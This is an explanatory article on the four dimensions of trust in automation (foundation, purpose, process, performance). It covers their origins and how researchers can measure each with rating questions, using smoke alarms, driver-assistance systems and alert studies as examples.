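# The four dimensions of trust in automation and how to measure them with rating questions

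## What the four dimensions of trust are

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, took up the subject because people rely on systems that are failing and switch off ones that would have helped. Many researchers divide trust into dimensions, since a user can trust one aspect of a system and doubt another. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray distinguished four. *Foundation* concerns whether a system obeys natural laws and the rules of society. *Purpose* concerns why its makers built it and whether the user accepts that aim. *Process* concerns how the system works and whether the user understands it. *Performance* concerns what the system does and whether the user can expect consistent, useful results.

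Suppose a researcher wants to measure such an attitude toward a household smoke alarm. The alarm is a simple alert, meaning that it gives one message, on or off, and leaves every action to the person. The researcher asks the owner to rate the statement "I can count on this alarm to sound when there is a fire" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement and its scale make up a rating question, and a rating question used alone to measure one dimension is called a single item. If the owner answers 6, the researcher learns something about how she judges the alarm's performance, but not whether she understands how it detects smoke, whether she leaves pans unattended because of it, or whether it deserves that rating.

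### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The definition above comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Because the definition includes a goal, trust is relative to a task. The owner can trust her alarm to detect smoke but not carbon monoxide. Vulnerability means she stands to lose something if the alarm fails. Lee and See hold that trust applies only when a person depends on a system, so a customer's rating of an alarm on a shop shelf would not measure trust in their sense.

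Some older definitions treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a few as the risky state or act itself. Lee and See organize these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The alarm owner believes that the battery is fresh and that the alarm went off the last time the toast burned. These beliefs shape her attitude, which is trust. Because she trusts the alarm, she intends to go upstairs while the soup simmers, and then she goes. Going upstairs is reliance, the behaviour of depending on the system. For an alert, reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent, and compliance means acting when it sounds.

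One step in this chain does not always lead to the next. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it, but don't have time to engage it or find that the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. People may also act on automation they don't trust. A tenant who thinks the alarm is nearly always reacting to toast may still leave the building every time, because staying in a real fire would be too dangerous.

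In experiments by Muir and Moray (1996), operators used automation they trusted, did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could control manually or hand over to automatic controllers. Their choices followed both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual skill. A statistical model that included trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three controllers. An operator with modest trust in the automation may therefore still hand over control if she has even less confidence in her own ability.

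This makes behaviour a poor measure of attitude. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) discusses a fatal crash in the United States in June 2016. The camera of a partly automated car had failed to detect a large white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. In the 37 minutes before the crash, the driver had held the steering wheel for 25 seconds. Liu and Hiraoka infer that he trusted the system too much, and they may well be right. But the 25 seconds measure his reliance on the system, and they acknowledge that a driver who overrated his own ability to step in could have driven the same way.

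Some researchers do not separate trust from reliance. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, observes that the field has no agreed definition of trust. He defines it as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation, which researchers can measure by what people say they intend to do or by what they do. But if use counts as trust, researchers cannot test whether trust leads to use. Ratings record attitudes, so Lee and See's separation suits them better, and a researcher who also wants to know about reliance has to observe it.

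### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Distrust can lead to disuse, as in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the controllers' benefit.

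Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's reliability, so a trust rating alone can't measure it. A rating of 6 is about right for an alarm that catches nearly every fire, but far too high for one with a flat battery. In these terms, low trust in a poor alarm is good calibration and does not count as distrust.

Lee and See also describe two other ways trust can match capability well or badly. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. An owner who would rate her trust in an excellent alarm a 6 and in a terrible one a 5 has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An owner shows specificity if she trusts the alarm less during the week it chirps for a new battery.

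### Where the four dimensions come from

Lee and Moray also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) quotes Lee and Moray's definitions of the four dimensions. Performance rests on an "expectation of consistent, stable, and desirable performance or behavior", process rests on an understanding of the qualities that govern behaviour, and purpose rests on underlying motives or intents. Foundation is the "fundamental assumption of natural and social order" that the other levels of trust require.

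By that wording, performance, process and purpose are grounds for trusting a particular machine, while foundation is a condition for having any such grounds. An owner who expects her smoke alarm to work tomorrow because it worked today assumes, without thinking about it, that smoke will behave as it always has. Inagaki thinks foundation and purpose seldom cause trouble with technical devices, which affects how many questions a researcher needs to ask.

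The ideas are older than research on automation. The sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished three expectations in his 1983 book *The Logic and Limits of Trust*. As Luhmann (2000) summarises them in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, people expect the natural and moral order to continue, expect others to be technically competent in their roles, and expect them to honour a duty to put other people's interests before their own. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna wrote in 1985 that partners in close relationships first look for predictability, then for dependability, and finally have faith in each other. Shoshana Zuboff found a similar progression in a 1988 study of workers adapting to new technology. Their trust began with trial and error, then came from understanding how the technology operated, and ended in a leap of faith.

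The table lists these next to the four dimensions. The matches for performance, process and purpose come from Lee and See, except the one for Barber's first expectation.

| Dimension | Barber | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Continuing natural and moral order | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Performance | Technical competence | Predictability | Trial-and-error experience |
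| Process | No clear counterpart | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Duty towards others | Faith | Leap of faith |

Lee and See call Barber's first expectation "persistence" and classify it under process. That is hard to accept, because Luhmann summarizes the expectation as a belief that the natural and moral order will continue. This belief is nearly the same as Lee and Moray's assumption of natural and social order, and it has little to do with understanding how a machine works. Foundation therefore has a precursor in Barber but not in the other two.

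Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence helps explain why foundation fits poorly with the other three dimensions. In his theory, a person trusts when she chooses between alternatives knowing she may regret her choice, as when she hires a babysitter instead of staying home. If she goes for a walk without considering that a car might leave the road and hit her, she has confidence. Most of foundation is confidence in this sense, because users do not weigh an alternative to it.

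Process poses a different problem because it is so broad. For Lee and See, it covers a colleague's consistency and openness as well as a machine's algorithms, because in each case a person trusts the agent's qualities rather than its individual actions. They say that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving their goals. These are separate conditions, since a user may understand how a cheap alarm works and conclude from this that the design is unsuitable for a kitchen. If a question covered only understanding, this user would still get a high score on process.

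### How four became three

Lee and See keep performance, process and purpose, which they credit to Lee and Moray, but do not list foundation. They start from a 1995 model of trust between people by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who named ability, integrity and benevolence as the bases of trust. Lee and See then sort the characteristics that 14 studies had proposed into their three dimensions. They probably leave out foundation because it describes the world around the trusted person or thing, while nearly all of these characteristics describe the person or thing itself.

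Later authors have mistaken the shorter list for the original. The 2022 paper *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* states that Lee and Moray adapted the model of ability, integrity and benevolence into three dimensions. They could not have, because Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published that model three years after Lee and Moray set out their four dimensions.

For most machines, little is lost by using three dimensions instead of four. But the three leave no place for a system that works as its designers intended, serves an aim the user accepts, and still breaks the rules of the society in which someone uses it. An analyst would have to record such a case under performance, where it would look like a fault.

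Bonnie Muir's related model of 1994 crosses Barber's three expectations with the three stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, as Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Muir's predictability, dependability and faith are close to performance, process and purpose, and Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) pair them in that order in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*. Muir's terms also describe how trust grows with experience, whereas Lee and Moray's describe what trust is about, and a user can hold views on all of it from the first day.

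Experiments have not settled the order in which the dimensions of trust develop. Muir and Moray predicted that predictability would come first and faith last, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the opposite. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. In Jieun Lee's thesis, dependability was generally the best predictor across two studies with a pasteurisation plant and one with partly automated driving, though the first study had only 12 participants. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) called for further replications in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*. Until those replications agree, a high rating on performance and a low one on process is not reliable evidence that trust is at an early stage.

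People may also separate the dimensions less clearly before they use a system. Cui and colleagues found that answers about products people had used fell into Lee and See's three dimensions, while answers about products they had not yet tried fell into only two.

### Overtrust in each dimension

Liu and Hiraoka restate the four dimensions in plain terms and give a driving example for each. A system satisfies the foundation dimension if it complies with the laws of nature and the order of society, purpose if the user can accept its aim, process if the user can clearly understand its workings, and performance if the user can expect it to work stably and as desired. Liu and Hiraoka define overtrust as a driver trusting a system that cannot handle the driving task at hand. This makes overtrust a yes-or-no judgement about one situation, whereas Lee and See treat it as a mismatch that comes in degrees.

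- **Foundation.** Someone in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left, drives a car whose automation follows another country's rules. The car may break Japanese law or misread a sign that exists only in Japan, and the driver does not know that the rules differ.
- **Purpose.** A driver takes adaptive cruise control for automatic emergency braking. Both control the car's speed, but cruise control is there to reduce the driver's physical work, and some versions release control below a minimum speed. The driver expects it to handle an emergency and it does not.
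- **Process.** A driver uses lane keeping on a road with unclear lane lines, unaware that the system needs its cameras to detect those lines.
- **Performance.** A driver expects emergency braking to work in all weathers. Raindrops and snowflakes reflect the millimetre waves of a radar and can cause false detections, while glare and shadow disturb a camera.

The examples are useful partly because they don't fit the labels neatly. The driver who mistakes cruise control for emergency braking misunderstands the aim of cruise control but doesn't object to it. Her case fits Lee and See's account of purpose, which concerns whether people use the automation as its designer intended, better than Liu and Hiraoka's, which concerns whether the user accepts the aim.

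The last two examples also overlap. Neither driver knows what the sensors need in order to work, and the same ten-minute explanation would help both. But one is wrong about how the system finds its way, and the other about how well it will do in the rain. Lee and See expect beliefs about one dimension to affect beliefs about another, since people infer how a system works from its results and estimate its results from what they know about how it works. Answers to separate questions about process and performance may therefore be correlated.

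### Whether one failure is enough for distrust

Liu and Hiraoka claim that a user will distrust a system if even one of the four dimensions remains unsatisfied. They offer no evidence for this, and taken literally it contradicts their own examples. The driver on the road with unclear lines trusts the lane keeping system even though he does not understand how it works, which leaves the process dimension unsatisfied. The claim must therefore be about what users believe. A driver who wrongly thinks he understands the system has no reason to withhold trust because of the process dimension.

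Even in this form the rule is doubtful. Many people would say they trust a smoke alarm but have no idea how it detects smoke. Sheridan argues that the importance of any attribute depends entirely on context. In his example of a nuclear power plant, the mechanism that drops control rods into the reactor must act at once and without an operator, so its statistical reliability is critical and nearly every other ground for trust is irrelevant. His example of an espresso machine gives the rule some support, since a buyer may return one in disgust because the instructions are too poor to follow. A single failing is enough in that case, although returning a machine need not express distrust. Sheridan has no data either, but the rule allows no exceptions, so one plausible exception is enough to cast doubt on it.

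Lee and See's review suggests that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. They report that trust can be quite robust when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on only one. If losing any single ground destroyed trust, each extra ground would make trust more fragile. However, some of the research they review does support the rule that losing one ground is fatal. Managers badly damage trust when their actions contradict the intentions they convey, and evidence of reliability may not help at all when people are worried about values. These findings concern people in organisations, so applying them to machines requires caution, but they suggest that good performance may compensate least for weakness in purpose.

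A machine's performance affects how much people trust it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and that a failure changes it much more than a success does. In John Lee's experiments, a fault affected trust over several trials. Jieun Lee found that trust could recover once the machine had run without error again.

Liu and Hiraoka's rule is still useful because people with the same average rating can have different concerns. An owner who rates her alarm 7 for performance and 1 for process has a mean of 4, and so does a neighbour who answers 4 to both questions. The owner may want an explanation of how the alarm works, while the neighbour may doubt that it works at all.

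## Deciding whether foundation and purpose need a question

Measuring all four dimensions takes at least four rating questions, which participants may have to answer after every trial of an experiment. For a simple alert, the researcher can perhaps leave out the questions about foundation and purpose. A smoke alarm, for example, works by ordinary physics and breaks no law, so its owner has no reason to doubt its foundation. Its purpose is not in doubt either, because nearly everyone knows that it exists to warn people of fire and hardly anyone objects to that. Owners would therefore give the alarm the same high rating on both dimensions, and the researcher could not use those ratings to tell one owner from another or a good design from a bad one. Questions about process and performance are still useful, because owners differ in how well they understand the alarm and how much they rely on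 it.

Foundation and purpose are trivial here only because these users have settled them, and both still matter. If tenants learned that their landlord's smoke alarms also recorded conversations, most would stop caring how well the alarms detected smoke.

The argument is based on the definitions, not on an experiment. Inagaki's view that foundation and purpose seldom cause trouble with technical devices supports it, but that view is an opinion. The weak step is inferring what owners believe about the alarm from what the alarm is like, and a researcher can check that inference.

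Researchers often leave out purpose simply to save time. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) took only two statements from a questionnaire by Moritz Körber, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", to spare blind and visually impaired participants a long survey. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), a study of people in moving vehicles, used Körber's questions on understanding and general trust but not those on the developers' intentions. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, asked for one overall rating of a collision warning on a 10-point scale. An overall rating can still reflect purpose. A driver who suspects that the carmaker installed the warning to protect itself from lawsuits can rate it lower for that reason, but the researcher will not know why the rating is low.

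### Ceiling effects

Suppose 40 owners rate the statement "I accept what this alarm is for" from 1 to 7. Thirty-eight answer 7 and two answer 6. The mean is 6.95 and the standard deviation, which describes how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 0.22. If the researcher asks whether owners who accept the aim more also leave pans unattended more often, the answer depends on the two who chose 6. If all 40 had answered 7, she could not calculate a correlation, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which would be zero.

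A mean close to either end of a scale limits the spread of the ratings. If ratings on a scale from *a* to *b* have mean *m*, their standard deviation cannot be larger than √((*b* − *m*)(*m* − *a*)), apart from a small correction for sample size. On the seven-point scale, this limit is 3 for a mean of 4 and about 0.55 for a mean of 6.95.

If all forty owners answer 7, they may hold the same view. The statement may also be so easy to agree with that people with different views all choose the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. For example, an owner who has never thought about the alarm's aim and one who campaigns for compulsory alarms would both answer 7.

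When nearly everyone gives high ratings, even a good questionnaire can have a low Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that comes close to 1 when people's answers to several questions rise and fall together. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025) had 20 hospital patients rate the usability of an AI system. The mean was 90.6 out of 100, and every patient strongly agreed that the system was easy to use, but alpha was only 0.44. Russ and colleagues attributed this to the very limited variance. The ten questions may have been sound, but the answers varied too little to rise and fall together.

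A researcher who suspects a ceiling can examine a measure whose scores lie further below the maximum. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) did this in *A-SAW* with quality scores for software design documents. Documents drafted by an AI agent averaged 89%, against 58% for documents that people had written without the new tools, and the standard deviation fell from 19.2 to 3.8. Scores near the maximum have little room to vary, so Klatt and colleagues also examined traceability, on which the agent's documents averaged 79%. The standard deviation for traceability fell from 22.9 to 7.4, so the ceiling probably does not explain all of the narrowing. A researcher with 40 sevens could likewise try a more demanding statement, such as "This alarm sounds only in situations where I want a warning". That statement would measure something slightly different, however, since an owner could disagree with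 it because of false alarms.

A question that everyone answers alike takes up participants' time, and it can also hide low trust in the other dimensions if the researcher averages the answers. An owner who answers 7 for foundation, 7 for purpose, 3 for process and 4 for performance has a mean of 5.25, which looks like fairly high trust, but her mean for process and performance, the two dimensions in doubt, is 3.5.

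### Eight types of alarm

The closest documented case of setting purpose aside is a driving simulator study of collision warnings. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) varied process and performance but kept the system's purpose the same for every driver. They did not argue that purpose was trivial, and they noted that an experimenter could vary it by instructing drivers that the system warns of potential threats or that it warns only of imminent collisions.

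For Lees and Lee, purpose concerns which situations the designers meant to trigger a warning. This is narrower than "to warn people of danger" and less obvious to users. Two drivers can agree that a collision warning exists to prevent crashes but disagree about whether it should sound when a parked car begins to pull out.

Lees and Lee classify alarms into eight types by combining three yes-or-no properties, each matching a dimension of trust. An alarm is intended if the designers meant it to sound in that situation (purpose), predictable if the driver can understand why it sounded (process), and useful if it helps the driver deal with a threat (performance).

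| Alarm type | Intended | Predictable | Useful | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps drivers respond to hazards and promotes trust |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No | Helps drivers understand the system, but annoys them if frequent |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes | Drivers may ignore it, depending on their trust |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No | Lowers trust and compliance |
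| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes | May raise trust, but drivers may start using the system in ways its designers did not intend |
| Inadvertent or nuisance | No | Yes | No | Helps drivers understand the system, but may undermine its credibility |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes | May raise trust, but drivers may start using the system in ways its designers did not intend |
| False | No | No | No | Gives no indication of hazards and may undermine trust |

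The four unintended types can renew doubts about purpose, but to different degrees. In a fortuitous alarm, for example, steam from a forgotten kettle sets off a smoke alarm, and the owner gets to the kitchen before the kettle boils dry. If this happens often enough, she may start using the alarm as a kettle timer and leave the kitchen more readily. An unforeseen alarm can mislead her in the same way, and she also does not know what set it off. Steam from the shower causes an inadvertent alarm, which may make her wonder what the alarm is supposed to detect. When a worn sensor sets it off at three in the morning, she will more likely conclude that the alarm is broken and lower her rating for performance.

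Unnecessary alarms can also raise the issue, even though the designers intended them. A driver who gets a warning whenever someone parks nearby understands the warning but may think its designers misjudged what is dangerous. The wording of the questions largely determines whether she lowers her rating for purpose or for performance.

Beliefs about purpose also determine what counts as good performance. Suppose a system gives ten warnings. Four come before imminent collisions, five concern potential threats that fade away, and one has no identifiable cause. A driver who expects warnings of potential threats will consider nine of the ten correct, while one who expects warnings only of imminent collisions will consider four correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real hazard, is therefore 90% for the first driver and 40% for the second. Unless the researcher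 tells both drivers what the system is for, their performance ratings will differ partly because they disagree about its purpose.

Researchers studying AI agents have met the same difficulty. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) describe a person's beliefs about an agent as a model that includes what the agent can do (performance) and what goal it pursues (purpose). They adjusted each belief on its own in studies with human participants and found purpose hard to separate from performance. This is understandable, since nobody can judge whether an agent does well without some idea of what it is trying to do.

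### Users who mistake what a system is for

A user can believe that a system has an aim it does not have. Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, observed this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows the car to stay behind a vehicle in front. Twelve drivers used the system in a simulator over four days. It could brake at up to 0.25 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and did not respond to stationary objects. Itoh told the drivers that braking was limited, but did not tell them the limit or mention stopped vehicles.

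In most trials the car in front slowed moderately, and the system could match it. In 84 trials the car in front braked at 0.35 g, which was more than the system could match, and three drivers crashed once each. In the final trial the car in front, travelling at 100 km/h, changed lanes just before a stationary queue, and one of the 12 drivers ran into the queue. This driver said afterwards that they had expected the system to slow the car somewhat, but it never brakes for a stopped vehicle. Video showed that none of the four drivers who crashed was drowsy or distracted.

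Itoh attributes the three crashes under hard braking to overtrust in performance, and the crash into the queue to a misunderstanding of purpose. The distinction comes from a formal model. The trustworthiness of a system is the probability that it succeeds, weighted by how often each situation arises:

*T* = Σ *P*(success | situation) × *P*(situation)

The sum covers only situations that the designers meant the system to handle. In Itoh's example, 50% of situations need gentle braking, 30% moderate braking and 20% hard braking. The system always succeeds with gentle and moderate braking and succeeds nine times out of ten with hard braking, so *T* = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. A driver's trust is a similar sum, but it uses the driver's own list of situations and estimates of success. Drivers overtrust performance if their list includes situations beyond the system's design, such as braking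 at 0.35 g, and overtrust purpose if they expect the system to do a different job.

The driver who hit the queue would probably have given cruise control a high rating for purpose, since nothing suggests that this driver objected to its aim. A researcher could therefore collect 12 high ratings, conclude that purpose was trivial and miss the one misunderstanding that led to a crash. A factual question, such as "What will the system do if the traffic ahead is standing still?", would be more likely to reveal it.

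One driver in a simulator is weak evidence, but Itoh also cites earlier research. In a simulator experiment that Nilsson published in 1995, some drivers approaching a stopped queue did not intervene because they believed cruise control could handle it. Dickie and Boyle reported in 2009 that many drivers did not know about this limitation. How far the problem extends to simple alerts is less clear. Itoh thinks drivers may have formed the false expectation by repeatedly watching the system slow down behind vehicles that were stopping. A smoke alarm takes no action that its owner could misread in this way, but she may still believe that it detects carbon monoxide. A high rating for purpose would not reveal that mistake either.

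Signals can also be less clear to the public than to their designers. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021) examined displays on the outside of automated vehicles that show pedestrians what the vehicle intends to do. Participants found it easier to understand the vehicle's intention and predict its behaviour after the researchers had explained the rationale of the display. Such an explanation covers how the signal works as well as why it is there, so the improvement may come from understanding the process as much as the purpose. Still, the result suggests caution about assuming that a new signal's purpose is obvious.

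### Alerts whose senders users may doubt

Earthquake warnings on smartphones seem to fit the argument well. They have one message, and few people would object to a few seconds to take cover. After a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) found that people trusted the alert more if it came before the shaking and less if it came during or after it. People who felt no shaking were more likely than expected to say they now trusted the alert less. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026), the helpfulness of the alert had the strongest association with changes in trust. The chi-square statistic, which grows as answers to two questions depart from what chance would produce, was 664.61 for helpfulness, 186.29 for whether the alert arrived before the shaking, and 15.64 for how the phone presented it.

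All of these factors concern what the alert did and when. This is the pattern to expect if users take purpose for granted, but it does not prove it, since someone who distrusts the sender may also find the alert unhelpful. The ranking is also rough, because the chi-square statistic depends partly on how many answer categories a question has.

If someone can forge the alert, a text message that tells people to leave their homes and tap a link for directions may come from the civil defence authority or from a thief. Recipients who know this have reason to doubt the message's foundation, since an impostor has no authority to issue warnings, and its purpose, since the sender may want their bank details. They may still trust the official warning system completely. A rating question has to state whether it refers to this message or to the official system, or the answers will mix the two.

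Some alerts are genuine but serve someone other than the person who hears them. Suppose an employer fits delivery vans with an alert that sounds when a driver has been parked for more than five minutes. The drivers know exactly how it works and have never known it to fail, so they rate process and performance highly, but they disagree about whether it is fair or insulting. The purpose question may separate these drivers better than any other, and a survey without it would show high trust in a device that half of them want removed.

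AI systems give users further reasons for doubt. A smoke alarm follows a fixed rule, but an AI assistant that decides which messages should interrupt the user applies somebody's idea of what is important, and its maker may profit from the user's attention. Zahedi and colleagues warn that an AI system may pursue goals that do not match the user's preferences, which a measure based on reliability alone would miss. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* keeps benevolent intention as one of its three bases of trust. It classifies fairness across demographic groups under ability, so missing more hazards for one group than another would be a performance problem for an alert. Where the law forbids such discrimination, it would also be a foundation problem.

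### Questions about purpose

Körber's questionnaire has the most direct questions about purpose. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* matches the questionnaire's parts to Lee and See's dimensions. Questions on competence and reliability cover performance, questions on understandability and predictability cover process, and questions on the intention of the developers cover purpose. The two questions on intention ask whether the developers are trustworthy and whether they take the user's well-being seriously.

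Russ and colleagues used the full questionnaire in the emergency department of a German university hospital in April 2025. Twenty patients with non-urgent complaints sat in a cabin where an animated figure asked about their symptoms while sensors recorded their vital signs. The system then suggested an urgency level and a diagnosis to the medical staff. The patients rated the system from 1 to 5.

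| What the questions covered | Number of questions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (developers' intentions) | 2 | 4.40 | 0.74 |
| Process (understandability and predictability) | 4 | 4.12 | 0.81 |
| Performance (reliability and competence) | 6 | 3.62 | 0.41 |
| General trust | 2 | 3.92 | 0.96 |

The patients disagreed with one another about purpose, which weakens the support that its mean of 4.40, the highest of any dimension, seems to give the triviality argument. On average, they thought better of the developers' intentions than of the system's competence. But if all 20 had scored purpose between 4 ("somewhat agree") and 5, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.5. It was 0.74, so at least one patient must have scored below 4.

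Purpose had a larger spread than performance, although its mean was closer to the ceiling. Part of the reason may be that purpose was averaged over two questions and performance over six. An average of more answers usually varies less, because chance ups and downs cancel out. The larger spread therefore doesn't show that the patients disagreed more about purpose. The study does show that a high mean is not enough to justify dropping a dimension. The sample also probably leaned towards people who like new technology, since five of the 25 patients the researchers approached declined to take part. And the system made medical suggestions, so its aims were much less simple than a smoke alarm's.

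A weakness of asking about developers is that users do not treat a system and its developers as one. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) reports an online game in which 147 people worked with an automatic target detector. After each round, the detector displayed a message that blamed its errors on itself, its developers or a third party's algorithm. Participants regarded the detector more favourably when it took the blame than when it blamed its developers. Someone may therefore trust the developers but not their product, or the reverse, so a researcher who uses Körber's questions should report the result as a belief about the developers.

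Eric Chancey's scale, another questionnaire about trust in automation, covers purpose with "faith" questions. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers with an AI scheduling tool, adapted a question of this kind from an older scale. People rate whether they believe the system's advice "even when I don't know for certain that it is correct". For a smoke alarm, this would mean believing the alarm when no smoke is visible. The wording fits Lee and See's pairing of faith with purpose, but it does not mention aims. An owner may believe the alarm only because it has always been right, in which case her answer reflects performance. Körber's questions are better for measuring whether users accept what an alert is for.

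Other researchers have asked about bad intentions. The trust survey by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* applied to a decision aid, includes statements that the aid is deceptive and that it behaves in an underhanded manner. These statements could be useful for alerts that someone might forge or that serve another party. A third statement concerns suspicion of the aid's "intents, actions, or outputs". Someone who agrees may be worried about any of the three, so it is a poor measure of purpose alone.

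Khan and Buck also include a study in which Theodore Jensen and colleagues used five statements to measure the benevolence of a drone system. The 163 participants watched a video about a hypothetical drone that helps a law enforcement agency find human traffickers, and imagined operating it. One statement was that the system would operate in the participant's best interest, and another was that it would be concerned about the well-being of civilians. The answers were consistent across the statements, with an alpha of 0.85. Such statements would be odd for a smoke alarm, since few owners think their alarm can be concerned about people.

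The drone study also tests the triviality argument. Every video explained what the system was for, but participants still rated its benevolence differently, and ratings were higher among those who said they were more willing to take financial risks. People can therefore hold different views of a system's purpose even after receiving the same instructions. However, an armed drone is far more contentious than an alert, so opinions about an alert should differ less.

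The evidence is mixed on whether people think of purpose as a separate dimension. Cui and colleagues found two dimensions for products people had not yet tried, one for purpose and one that blended performance and process. This favours a separate question for purpose, but the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the answers will partly depend on performance. Both findings can be true, because Cui and colleagues looked at how answers group together, while Zahedi and colleagues changed what people believed.

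### Questions about foundation

Foundation appears to have no validated question, that is, one whose developers have shown that it measures this dimension. Körber's six groups of questions do not cover foundation, and neither do Chancey's scale or the survey by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. The history of the idea may explain part of this gap. Muir's model kept Barber's expectation of persistence, the forerunner of foundation. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* suggests that persistence is better understood as predictability, the expectation that a machine will act tomorrow as it did today in similar circumstances. A question based on that reading would measure process or performance.

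The part of foundation that concerns natural laws is hard to ask about. The statement "I believe this alarm obeys the laws of physics" would puzzle most owners, and those who disagreed with it would probably have misread it. The part that concerns the rules of society is easier to ask about, at least indirectly. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that people in complex societies cannot assess every organisation they depend on, so they trust institutions to set rules and enforce them. On this view, trust in AI depends largely on trust in the institutions around it. For example, someone who receives an emergency alert assumes, without inspecting the transmitter, that the law limits who may send such alerts and that somebody would stop an impostor.

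Jensen and colleagues measured a belief of this kind, which they call structural assurance, or the belief that guarantees or safety nets will protect the user if something goes wrong. They adapted four questions from research on online shopping and information systems to refer to the law enforcement agency behind the drone, and the answers had an alpha of 0.95. Participants who scored one point higher on structural assurance rated the drone's ability, integrity and benevolence about 0.4 points higher, with the other factors in the analysis held constant. Because participants reported structural assurance and their views of the drone in one survey, the study cannot show which influences the other.

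These questions are the closest available substitute, but they measure trust in an institution. They would not detect the problem of a foreign car that misreads Japanese road signs, because its driver may strongly trust the Japanese authorities. In a case like that, a researcher has to write a new statement, such as "This system follows the rules that apply where I use it", and should say in her report that nobody has validated it.

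### A pilot check

Before dropping either dimension, a researcher can test it on a small group.

1. Recruit about 30 people from the population of the main study. Include every group and every alert design that the study will compare.
2. Before showing any rating questions, ask people to say in their own words what the alert is for, who sends it and which dangers it does not cover.
3. Ask for one rating of purpose and one of foundation, each on the scale that the main study will use.
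4. Look at how many people chose each answer as well as at the mean. Ask anyone who gave a rating below the top two points to explain it.
5. Drop a dimension only if nearly all the ratings are in the top two points, the descriptions are correct, and the answers do not differ between groups or designs.

"Nearly all" is a matter of judgement, and a small pilot cannot support a strict standard. If 30 out of 30 people give a top rating, up to about 10% of the population could still disagree. This limit is the solution to (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, where *p* is the share of dissenters at which a sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of including none. With 60 people, the limit is about 5%. Russ and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 12 people per group for pilot studies, but that rule is for estimating how much answers vary. If 12 people all gave a top rating, up to about 22% of the population could still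 disagree.

If several people wrongly describe the smoke alarm as detecting carbon monoxide, the researcher can correct this in the instructions and run the pilot again. If people understand the alarm's aim but give it low ratings because they dislike it, better instructions will not help and the purpose question has to stay.

The question should also stay, whatever the pilot shows, if the main study will change who sends the alert, what the alert is for or what happens to the data it collects, because the pilot participants rated the alert before the change. A researcher who drops both dimensions should give all participants the same written statement of the alert's aim and describe her results as ratings of process and performance rather than of trust as a whole.

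## Measuring whether users understand the alert

For the process question, people rate how well they think they know what triggers an alert. The owner of a smoke alarm should give a high rating if she believes she knows what sets it off and could explain why it sounded last night. Her rating measures this belief, which may be wrong.

Knowing what triggers an alert is different from knowing what it means. A hotel guest who hears a smoke alarm knows that there may be a fire and that he should leave, even if he doesn't know how the alarm detects one. Knowing the trigger is also different from being able to predict the next alert. An owner may know what sets off her alarm but not when it will next sound, because she can't predict fires. Her neighbour may correctly predict that his alarm will sound whenever he roasts a chicken, but wrongly believe that it reacts to heat rather than smoke.

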